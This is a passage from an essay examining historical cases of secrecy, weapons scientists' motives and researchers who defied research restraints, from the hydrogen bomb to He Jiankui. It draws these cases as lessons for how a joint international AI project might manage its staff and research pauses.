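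Patent holders with a larger share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and firms without a government research contract. Companies that worked for the government could at least sell it what they could not sell elsewhere.

Gross also searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patent applications. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Patents that had stayed secret for a long time also led to fewer later inventions. Yet the secrecy orders did what the government wanted, since new terms from secret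 patents seldom appeared in other writing until the war ended.

This study does not measure how much inventors minded losing credit, because it is about companies, and a secrecy order took away sales and patent rights as well as recognition. Some firms may also have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks this is less likely because small firms reacted most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1951 law that extended secrecy orders into peacetime as a precedent for controlling AI research. Gross's results suggest that such orders could drive small developers out of the field for years, which the proposal's supporters might count as a success.

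### Contented scientists and productive ones

Many weapons scientists seem to have been satisfied with internal credit, partly because the job had other attractions. Gusterson said in MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* that they liked having strong funding and a fair amount of freedom. Unlike university researchers, they did not have to constantly write grant proposals or fight for tenure, and industry would have restricted their research more. Security checks could also add to their pride by reminding them that they belonged to a select group, according to MIT Technology Review.

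Others were unhappy. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* reproduces passages from a 1990 book by Debra Rosenthal, who interviewed staff at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. A young weapons designer complained that nobody outside his group reviewed its work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. Some academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people doing classified research. Staff could not list secret projects on a public résumé, and one man said that the longer you stayed, the harder it was to leave. The Study Group is a critic of the laboratory and chose these passages, but Gusterson made a similar point when he said the scientists had "mortgaged their careers".

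A low resignation rate in a secret laboratory is weak evidence that people are content there, since some stay because they have nothing to show another employer. A joint project could make leaving easier by keeping a dated record of each person's work and confirming the quality of that work to future employers without describing it.

Good funding, interesting problems and the respect of colleagues kept scientists content, but productivity came from other things. The most productive secret programs had a clear goal and a result nobody could dispute, such as an explosion or a satellite in orbit. Secret programs did less well where progress depended on outsiders finding new uses for an idea, as with public-key cryptography. Even in weapons design, productivity did not last. Gusterson (2005) followed three generations of designers and concluded that the science had "simultaneously matured and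 withered". The end of testing and the shortage of new problems probably contributed, so secrecy may not have been the main cause.

Nearly everything known about these programs comes from people who joined them. Historians rarely hear from the graduate student who turned down Livermore because she wanted to publish. The famous refusals were for other reasons. Lise Meitner, who helped explain fission, declined to work on the atomic bomb because she wanted nothing to do with such a weapon. Physicists who simply preferred a university job had no reason to announce it, and laboratories had little reason to count them. Rosenthal spoke to one Los Alamos scientist whose doctoral adviser had warned him that secret work would cut him off from civilization. He went anyway, but nobody knows how many other students were put off by similar warnings.

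## Scientists who pressed for more powerful weapons

Nuclear weapons laboratories have never had commercial rivals. Only governments could buy a hydrogen bomb, and they controlled every laboratory that could design one. Some scientists in these programs still campaigned for weapons that nobody had asked for, which would be surprising if business competition were the main reason researchers push a technology forward. But these scientists also had a foreign enemy to worry about, and a joint AI project might have one too.

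### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of about that length, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) describes the argument that followed. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, later concluded that the government could safely have waited.

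Most of the proposed responses involved making more and better fission bombs, but one was to develop a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", as fast as possible. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion makes light nuclei fuse. Scientists thought it might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The physicist Edward Teller had been its leading advocate for years, though the government had never given it high priority. After the Soviet test, he and three Berkeley scientists, Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Wendell Latimer, set out to win over the government. York also names allies outside the laboratories, including Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program.

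The Commission turned to its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the nine met on October 29 and 30, 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight would endorse a crash program. Six of them wrote that nobody should ever build a Super because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Both groups thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway.

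In the same report, the advisers asked for more fission bombs, including some for battlefield use, and supported research on using a little fusion fuel to strengthen a fission explosion, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

The campaign for the Super had begun before the committee met. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces a letter of October 21 in which Oppenheimer told James Conant, another member of the committee, that "two experienced promoters have been at work", meaning Lawrence and Teller. Lawrence had gone to senators and some of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without first speaking to the Commission. Congress now wanted a Super quickly, and the chiefs seemed to have decided informally to give it priority.

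Oppenheimer later testified that until that autumn the military had shown no great interest in bigger bombs and had mainly wanted as many as it could get. The order of events suggests that scientists helped create the demand. But the Soviet test had also happened in the meantime, and the chiefs might have asked for the weapon without the scientists' encouragement.

Lawrence's argument was about the enemy. Glenn Seaborg, the absent committee member, wrote to Oppenheimer that Lawrence was asking whether the country was in a race and perhaps already behind. Seaborg deplored the prospect of such a huge effort, but said he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against it.

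Most of the commissioners sided with their advisers, and the committee stood by its report in December. President Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that the final meeting took only a few minutes and that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon.

The design everyone had been arguing about then turned out to be poor. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested it would fail or use up so much material that the country would have to give up too many atomic bombs. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites. That June the Commission gathered the leading weapons scientists in Princeton to discuss it. Gordon Dean, by then the chairman, recalled that everyone left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer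 was "almost thrilled". On November 1, 1952, the first device released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, partly because of his advice on the hydrogen bomb. He told the board that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about how to use it only after they have succeeded. Three days later he said the 1951 program had been "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

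Oppenheimer made the first remark, which people often quote as a confession on behalf of all scientists, while answering an accusation that he had obstructed the bomb. It therefore helped him to say that he had supported the bomb as soon as somebody found a good design. He also gave the board a different reason. If the committee had known in 1949 what it learned later, he said, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of Soviet hands and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. He expected some of his former colleagues to disagree.

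Even taken at face value, the remark is not evidence that Oppenheimer wanted credit. He called Teller the principal inventor and described his own contribution as useful but not very ingenious. His excitement about other people's idea fits curiosity better than a wish for priority. Hinton's comment that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet" could also reflect either motive. Oppenheimer's change of mind suggests that researchers in a joint project would find a pause easy to accept while progress was slow, and much harder once somebody had found a promising method. Some of the researchers who wanted to try the method would not have invented it.

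Teller's behavior is better evidence of a wish for recognition. Los Alamos chose another physicist, Marshall Holloway, to lead the construction of the first device, and Teller left the laboratory in the autumn of 1951, when the weapon he had wanted for years was within reach. Someone who cared only about the country having the bomb might have stayed to help. Teller also argued over credit for the design. In 1955 he published an article that gave Ulam a share of the credit, but he later called this a white lie. He evidently cared who had thought of the method, even though it was still secret and both men had worked for the same laboratory.

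He also left because he thought Los Alamos was too slow. He and Lawrence pressed for a second weapons laboratory, and Livermore opened in September 1952 with York as its first director. The government still had a monopoly, but now two of its own laboratories were competing. Livermore's staff had to make a name for themselves, so they tried riskier designs than Los Alamos did. Their first tests, in 1953, came after Los Alamos had built the device that worked, and were embarrassing failures.

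### Sakharov's torpedo

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also enjoyed the work. In his memoirs he called the physics of nuclear explosions a paradise for a theoretician, but he also wrote that he had believed the Soviet Union needed the bomb to balance American power.

In October 1961 Sakharov and his colleagues exploded the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 million tons of TNT. Afterward he looked for a way to deliver such a weapon and, without being asked, thought of a giant torpedo that a submarine could launch at an enemy port, with a warhead of 100 million tons. He discussed the idea with Admiral Pyotr Fomin, who was appalled at the number of civilians it would kill. Sakharov felt ashamed and dropped it.

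Sakharov already had moral concerns about nuclear testing when he did this work. In 1958 he had published an estimate of how many people would die from the radioactive fallout of nuclear tests, and in July 1961 he had asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to politicians, and Sakharov went on working on the enormous bomb.

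The following year the two Soviet weapons laboratories prepared to test very similar devices. Both served the same ministry, which could have ordered them to share a single test. Sakharov tried to have one of the tests canceled because he thought the fallout would kill people for no purpose. He failed, and wrote that he put his head on his desk and wept. He later encouraged the 1963 treaty that moved most nuclear testing underground.

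### Ovchinnikov and biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons program is an especially worrying case because the main foreign competitor had withdrawn. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972. At about that time Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who became a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the country's leaders to use new methods from molecular biology to develop weapons. Former members of the program, including Ken Alibek and Igor Domaradsky, say he helped persuade the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The government set up Biopreparat, which did secret weapons research behind a civilian front and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

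Ovchinnikov had an obvious scientific motive, because military money was a quick way to rebuild Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected genetics, had held the field back for decades with the support of Stalin and Khrushchev. Ovchinnikov could do secret work and still win public recognition, because his institute also did well in open science. In 1979 it published the sequence of bacteriorhodopsin, a protein that some microbes use to capture light, the same year as Har Gobind Khorana's group in the United States.

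We don't know how much Ovchinnikov cared about biological weapons for their own sake. He died in 1988, before anyone could publish an open account of the program, and the people who described his role had their own reputations to protect. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had secretly kept their own program. If they had been able to inspect American laboratories, Ovchinnikov might have found it harder to get funding.

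### Teller and the X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, scientists at Livermore were studying an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which they hoped could shoot down many missiles at once. President Reagan announced a search for missile defenses in March 1983. That December, Teller wrote to the White House science adviser that the laser was ready to move from research to engineering.

Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program at Livermore, thought this was a serious exaggeration. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Woodruff gave up his post in 1985. Physicists then found that mirrors in the measuring equipment had glowed in the heat of the explosions, which made the laser seem brighter than it was. The government abandoned the project in the early 1990s without building a weapon.

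Teller was in his seventies and famous, so he may have wanted a defense against Soviet missiles more than further credit. The claims also brought money to his laboratory and suited a president who wanted such a defense. Secrecy helped the claims survive because most physicists could not see the data. In a joint AI project, the governments in charge would need a way to hear directly from people like Woodruff. Otherwise, an eminent scientist could promise them a breakthrough, and colleagues who knew better might have no way to reply.

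### The laboratories after the last test

The American laboratories also defended nuclear testing. In 1978 President Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, warned him that the country might not be able to keep its weapons reliable without testing. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. The Joint Chiefs also opposed a ban, so Agnew may have exaggerated the directors' influence.

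The laboratories were much more cooperative in the 1990s, once the government had agreed to pay for the lasers and supercomputers that replaced nuclear tests. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a complete ban on testing. The new work was interesting in its own right. Physicists at Livermore spent years trying to ignite fusion fuel with the world's most powerful laser. In December 2022 they got more energy out of the fuel than the laser had delivered to it (3.15 megajoules from 2.05), and they could announce the result publicly.

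Offering the scientists a good experiment in exchange for the dangerous one probably helped, but the Soviet Union's collapse had also removed the strongest argument for new weapons, an argument Carter still faced in 1978. The exchange alone might not have persuaded them to give up the dangerous experiment.

The wish to design new weapons also persisted. In the 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a replacement warhead that the military could use without a test. Livermore won in 2007, but Congress refused to fund the warhead. New scientific work may have reduced the pressure to test without ending the pressure to build. The work also kept expert teams together, so the country could resume testing more easily if a president ordered it. A joint AI project that had its staff do safety research during a pause would similarly keep them in practice for the next large training run.

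### Scientists, politicians and fear

Several insiders blamed scientists for much of the arms race. One of them, Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote in *Britain and the bomb* (1981) that scientists who work for defense ministries and the arms industry "are not apostles of peace". But he also told political and military leaders to stop sheltering behind hard-line experts, which suggests that the leaders found those experts convenient.

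York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers' recommendation. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway, and that the United States would have started a crash program after a large Soviet test in August 1953. That test used some fusion fuel but was not of a true hydrogen bomb.

| | First large American hydrogen bomb test | First large Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
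|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of waiting | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible result of waiting | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's most probable case, the Soviet test would have come later than it did, because the American explosion had shown that a much better design existed and its fallout may have contained clues to it. Even in his worst case, the two countries would have reached the weapon within months of each other, and the United States had far more fission bombs in the meantime, including one with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT. If he is right, the campaigners greatly exaggerated the danger of waiting. He also saw a small chance that a delay would have led to an agreement not to build the weapon at all.

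York wrote long before Soviet scientists could speak freely. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the 1952 test, but a chemist absentmindedly poured the sample down the drain. He also thought Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. York's two main cases already allow for the Soviets carrying on, but Sakharov's view makes York's hope of an agreement less plausible, at least while Stalin was alive.

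Other writers place more weight on the rivalry between the two states. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, describes each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the details of the other's weapons programs. If so, a laboratory had little need to invent a threat. The hydrogen bomb also needed support from McMahon, Strauss and finally Truman, none of whom stood to gain scientific credit. Politicians can use scientists for their own purposes, too. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, York said the advisers had faced ideas "coming up from everywhere" about how to answer the Soviet test.

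### Innovation from below and from above

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista offered a way to reconcile these views in *Innovation and the Arms Race*. He compared how the two countries decided to develop nuclear weapons and found that the impulse came from different sources in each. The table draws on that book, the abstract of his thesis, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, and a 1988 article, *How technology fuels the arms race*.

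| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a new weapon | Researchers and military officials | Political leaders |
| How it gains support | Its promoters win over one part of the bureaucracy after another | The leaders concentrate resources on it |
| Part played by the foreign threat | It justifies a weapon that people already want | It prompts the leaders to act |
| What the system does well | Producing new ideas | Making weapons in large numbers |

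Evangelista attributed the difference to how each country organized research. Soviet industry was suited to mass-producing fairly simple goods, and secrecy and strict divisions between departments discouraged people from suggesting anything new.

The American hydrogen bomb fits Evangelista's account well, since Teller had wanted the weapon for years before the Soviet test provided a reason to build it. Evangelista's own main example was the development of battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Oppenheimer's committee had recommended these weapons in the same report that opposed the Super, and York says Oppenheimer went on promoting them strongly. So the scientists best known for restraint were also pushing from below, but for a different weapon.

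The Soviet cases fit the pattern less well. Sakharov proposed his torpedo from below, and the proposal went nowhere, as Evangelista would expect. Ovchinnikov's proposal also came from a scientist, but it succeeded. He had unusual access to the leadership, and he could point to advances in Western biology, so he was asking Soviet leaders to respond to a foreign development, as they usually did.

A joint AI project would have features of both systems. If its directors divided secrets between teams and controlled all the large computers, they would probably hear fewer unwelcome proposals from their staff, but they might also get fewer good ideas. Its researchers could still lobby politicians, as Lawrence did when he got around the Atomic Energy Commission by talking to members of Congress. The staff of MacAskill's proposed project could lobby members of nine national legislatures.

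### Scientists who left or objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who resigned from the laboratory for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready.

Rotblat's departure shows that scientists don't always want to go on, but the behavior of those who stayed is more informative. Germany, the rival that had driven the project, surrendered in May 1945, yet the staff at Los Alamos worked harder than ever. In an essay published in 1985, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues had given for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they discussed what to do with the bomb.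 Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts.

This is about as close as history comes to an experiment in which a competitor disappears and the project continues. It is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan, the Army ran the laboratory, and the first test was only about two months away. Rotblat was also recalling conversations from forty years earlier. But in 1954 Oppenheimer described a wish to see the answer, and neither man mentioned a wish to be known for it.

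In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote to the government to oppose a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place and predicted an arms race if the government ignored the advice. The committee did not ask anybody to stop building the weapon. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part of the work, so its scientists had more time to think about the consequences and less to lose from a delay. A few days later Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton told the government they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

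Seaborg signed the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, but four years later he could not bring himself to oppose the hydrogen bomb. Fermi supported using the atomic bomb in 1945 and opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, then helped with its calculations after Truman had decided to build it. Scientists' views evidently depended on the weapon, the enemy and the date, so it would be unwise to sort the staff of a joint AI project into people who push for more powerful systems and people who hold back.

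The six members of the General Advisory Committee who said that nobody should ever build a Super are perhaps the strongest counterexample. They understood the physics, expected the weapon to be feasible and had more influence than almost any other scientists in the country. But they were advisers with established reputations, and most of them would not have designed the weapon themselves. After Truman's decision they gave technical advice on how to build it and, according to Oppenheimer, never questioned the policy again. A project's directors could therefore get more detached advice from senior scientists who have no part in the experiment they are judging.

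### Cases chosen for their drama

Historians write about Teller because he got his way and about Rotblat because he was unusual, so their cases don't show how often weapons scientists pressed for more powerful weapons. Thousands of people worked in the laboratories, and most of them probably did what their managers asked and sent no letters to the White House. Teller's personality also partly explains the hydrogen bomb, the founding of Livermore and the X-ray laser, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent cases.

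Failed proposals are even easier to miss. In 1954 Livermore suggested a bomb with a yield of 10 billion tons of TNT, about 1,000 times that of the device tested in 1952. The government never built it, and few people have heard of it. If officials quietly turned down dozens of less spectacular ideas, scientists pressed for more weapons than the famous cases suggest and succeeded less often.

The sources make the problem worse because all three men had a reason to stress how attractive the work had been. Oppenheimer spoke under accusation, Sakharov wrote as a critic of the state he had armed, and York regretted a weapon he had helped to develop. Scientists who designed bombs because it was a steady job would have had less reason to write memoirs.

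A fairer test would examine every proposal a laboratory made over ten or twenty years, recording who started each one, what the outside threat was at the time, and whether the government accepted it. Much of that record is still secret. Evangelista's comparison of two countries came closest, but he too studied pivotal decisions, so he could say more about where successful weapons began than about how many scientists wanted one.

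## Scientists who were held back and went elsewhere

Physicists who wanted a hydrogen bomb had to persuade a government, because nobody else could build one. Biologists can often work with far fewer resources, so a public project or a safety rule constrains them less. Some have responded to such obstacles by moving to a private company or a foreign hospital.

### Craig Venter and the human genome

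The Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990 as a 15-year plan to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Public and charitable funders in six countries eventually took part, which makes it a useful precedent for a joint AI project. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

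Craig Venter ran one of the world's largest DNA-sequencing laboratories at another part of NIH. He had funding to study genes active in the brain, but he wanted money from Watson's office to expand. Robert Cook-Deegan's book *The Gene Wars* describes how the plan failed. Watson was enthusiastic at first and spoke of giving him $5 million. But many molecular biologists opposed large-scale sequencing, and some called the new automatic machines "$100,000 paperweights", even though Venter's group was getting good results from them.

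Watson could have funded Venter's proposal after an internal review. Instead, his office sent it to the panel that judged university applications, which added six to eight months to a discussion that had already lasted over a year. The panel gave it too low a priority for funding. Officials told Venter that a revised version would probably succeed, but he withdrew the proposal in April 1991, complaining that the bureaucracy could not keep up with the field.

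The two men also disagreed about what to sequence. Only a small part of human DNA carries instructions for making proteins. Venter wanted to start there, reading a short "tag" from each gene to find new genes quickly. Watson thought the tags were useful but gave priority to complete maps of the genome. Then NIH applied for patents on hundreds of Venter's tags, although nobody knew what most of the genes did. At a Senate meeting in July 1991, Watson called this lunacy and said the machines "could be run by monkeys". He resigned nine months later, and the Patent Office eventually rejected the applications, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 39*.

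Venter accepted a private offer to found The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit laboratory. According to Lewis in *Sequencing Stakes*, a related for-profit company, Human Genome Sciences, would market most of the tags TIGR discovered. Venter's team left NIH with him in 1992, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute. The investor Wallace Steinberg promised them about $70 million, 14 times the sum Watson had mentioned.

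Venter returned to the public project for a while. NIH rejected TIGR's 1994 proposal to sequence a bacterium, but TIGR did it anyway and in 1995 published the first complete genome of a free-living organism. Early in 1996 NIH gave TIGR one of its first grants for human sequencing. Venter also attended at least part of a meeting in Bermuda where the project's leaders agreed to put new sequences online every day (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*).

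In May 1998 Venter broke away again. Perkin-Elmer, the parent company of the leading maker of sequencing machines, founded Celera Genomics with about $300 million and made him its president. The public project first mapped the genome and then sequenced segments whose positions it knew. Celera planned to sequence random fragments of the whole genome and have computers fit them together, a faster but riskier method called shotgun sequencing. It aimed to finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project, and to sell access to its database, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

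The public project asked for more money and decided to produce a rough draft first. By March 1999 its leaders were promising that draft for the spring of 2000. John Sulston, who ran the main British sequencing center, recalled that it disturbed him to no longer run the world's largest center, because whoever had the most machines could dominate on speed.

*Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits Celera with spurring a project that had sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome in 11 years. This probably gives Celera too much credit. The public scientists had spent much of that time on maps and smaller genomes, and Sulston and his American colleague Robert Waterston already believed in the mid-1990s that they could finish before 2005. Both sides also bought the same new machines. But the public project switched to a rough draft after Celera's announcement,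 and Hill and Stein's model predicts a similar choice when a rival appears, which is to finish sooner and accept lower quality.

On June 26, 2000, the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House, as *Ethical considerations in utilizing artificial intelligence* describes. Aristides Patrinos, a Department of Energy official, had arranged this by privately bringing together Venter and Francis Collins, Watson's successor. Because they shared the announcement, neither side had to rush out a claim to beat the other. The drafts still had many gaps, and the public project did not declare its sequence complete until April 2003.

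Celera also benefited from the public project it was trying to beat. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* notes that Celera combined its own data with the public data to assemble its genome. A secretive joint AI project would give a breakaway rival less help of this kind.

It is hard to say how much Venter wanted to be first for its own sake. He wanted quicker decisions and a different method, and private investors offered far more money than NIH had. Celera also had a commercial reason to hurry, since few customers would pay for a sequence they could get for free. NIH might have kept him in 1991 by funding him promptly, for a fraction of the cost of the later race, though he might have accepted Steinberg's offer anyway. The directors of a joint AI project would face a similar choice whenever a talented researcher wanted to try a method that most colleagues disliked.

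### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Nobody had ordered Venter to stop sequencing, but in 1974 biologists did ask each other to stop some of the most exciting experiments in their field. They had just learned to splice DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared it might create dangerous bacteria.

Paul Berg of Stanford led the committee that called for the pause. He had already dropped his own plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria, after Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called to dissuade him. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the committee asked researchers to suspend experiments involving animal tumor viruses and any that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California decided that research should resume under strict rules. NIH issued detailed guidelines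 in 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a presidential commission on human cloning, reports no known violation of the voluntary moratorium. He attributes this mainly to real concern about safety, and says that biologists later kept to the guidelines partly because a breach could have lost them public trust. The forbidden experiments required no unusual equipment, so practical difficulty cannot explain the compliance. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, and the leaders in the field who asked for it would be holding back too. A scientist who complied had little reason to expect a respected rival to publish first.

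### The race to clone insulin

The guidelines that followed were harder to obey because they allowed scientists to race but restricted their tools. By early 1977, teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were competing to clone the insulin gene by copying it into bacteria. A bacterium that made human insulin could be extremely valuable for treating diabetes.

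The UCSF team wanted to use a new plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria. In January an NIH committee provisionally approved it, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify the plasmid. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard about the approval through two telephone calls. He apparently thought it was enough and began using the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. His colleague Peter Seeburg made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

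Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that NIH had not certified the plasmid, but by early March he had finished the work and confirmed that he had the gene. On March 19 he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with an older plasmid, which NIH certified in April. UCSF announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. Cook-Deegan notes that the competition moved hour by hour while the NIH committee met four times a year.

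*Science* revealed the breach that September. Other scientists had begun to question how UCSF had finished so quickly under the rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). The plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and neither UCSF nor NIH punished anyone. But a federal judge later questioned UCSF's account of the episode in a dispute over the insulin patent.

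In 1978 the Harvard team, led by Walter Gilbert, legally avoided the restrictions on human genes by taking its work to Porton Down, a British military research site with a high-security laboratory. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists from City of Hope and the company Genentech won the race that year with genes they had built chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The rules had slowed some methods more than others, and the competitors looked for the fastest one left.

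### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went abroad without permission. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA ethics committee to let him try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. He resisted sending the plan to outside experts because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. UCLA let him reject direct competitors as reviewers, but all four experts it consulted thought the experiment was premature.

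In July 1980, before the UCLA committee had decided on his proposal, Cline treated a woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he treated the second patient. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy* records no clinical benefit.

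Rumors reached an NIH scientist who was also working on gene therapy, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reports that UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as division chief during its investigation. He later resigned as department chair and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money or for similar research.

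Cline said he had acted in his patients' interests. Cook-Deegan doubts this because Cline deceived the patients and had little evidence that the treatment would work, and he concludes that "scientific priority and fame are powerfully seductive". Cline's secrecy toward competitors supports Cook-Deegan's view. But Cline also denied having done the experiments when an NIH ethicist asked him, which is hard to square with wanting priority unless he was waiting for a result worth announcing.

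### Pausing influenza research

Two influenza teams caused alarm in late 2011 by altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. In January 2012 they and 37 other leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. They extended it to about a year, and there is no well-known case of a signer breaking it.

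The pause set Fouchier and Kawaoka back less than it might seem, because they had already finished the disputed experiments. *Nature* and *Science* published their papers in May and June 2012, while the pause was still in force. They had to wait to begin their next experiments, but so did their main rivals. A pause in AI would be easier to accept if it likewise began after the leading teams had secured credit for their latest results. Influenza researchers also depended on expensive high-security laboratories and government grants, so anyone who defied the pause would have struggled to continue elsewhere.

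### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and most scientists in the field thought it far too early. He did the work in China rather than going abroad, and the court that convicted him found that he had forged ethics documents and misled doctors into implanting the embryos.

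The court also said that He and two colleagues "craved fame and fortune", in the translation in South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years* translates the finding as "to seek fame and profit". Both articles report the same judgment, and the court had reason to blame individuals instead of the system that had failed to stop them.

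He Jiankui's own conduct is better evidence. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility not just to make a first but to make it an example. In its ethics application, his team hoped the work would stand out in an increasingly competitive field and predicted that it would surpass in vitro fertilization, which had earned its developer a Nobel Prize. He also hired an American publicist and recorded videos for the announcement. He may have wanted to help families too, but someone who wanted only that would not have needed to be first.

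A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. He was also banned for life from work in reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*. Makowski adds in *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* that he was out of prison by April 2022. By then China had made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

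### What made leaving possible

| Restraint | Who complied | Who left or defied it | Cost of the outside route | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project's funding and methods, 1990s | Most public laboratories | Venter, in 1992 and 1998 | About $70 million, then $300 million, paid by investors | Faster public project, joint announcement |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Apparently everyone | Nobody known | Little money, but a likely loss of respect | Federal guidelines |
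| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | Most laboratories | Ullrich and Seeburg, at first by mistake | Repeated work and trouble over a patent | Senate hearings, no penalties |
| Ethics review of gene therapy, 1980 | Other American researchers, as far as anyone knows | Cline | His chairmanship and several grants | National review of gene therapy |
| Influenza pause, 2012–13 | The signers | Nobody known | A new high-security laboratory and new funding | Research resumed |
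| Chinese limits on embryo editing, 2018 | Nearly everyone | He | Prison, a fine and a ban | Stricter criminal law |

Venter had what a scientist needs to leave: money, equipment, an organization willing to take him in and the prospect of recognition. Other scientists might dislike his methods or his business plan, but they would still credit him with sequencing the genome. Cline and He found the money, equipment and hospitals they needed, partly by deceiving people, but they misjudged how their peers would react, and their experiments made them notorious.

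The 1974 moratorium suggests that recognition can matter more than equipment. Many laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments, but a scientist who published one would have been seeking credit from the people who had agreed to wait. This inference rests on a handful of famous cases and may miss scientists who defied a pause, found nothing interesting and never told anyone.

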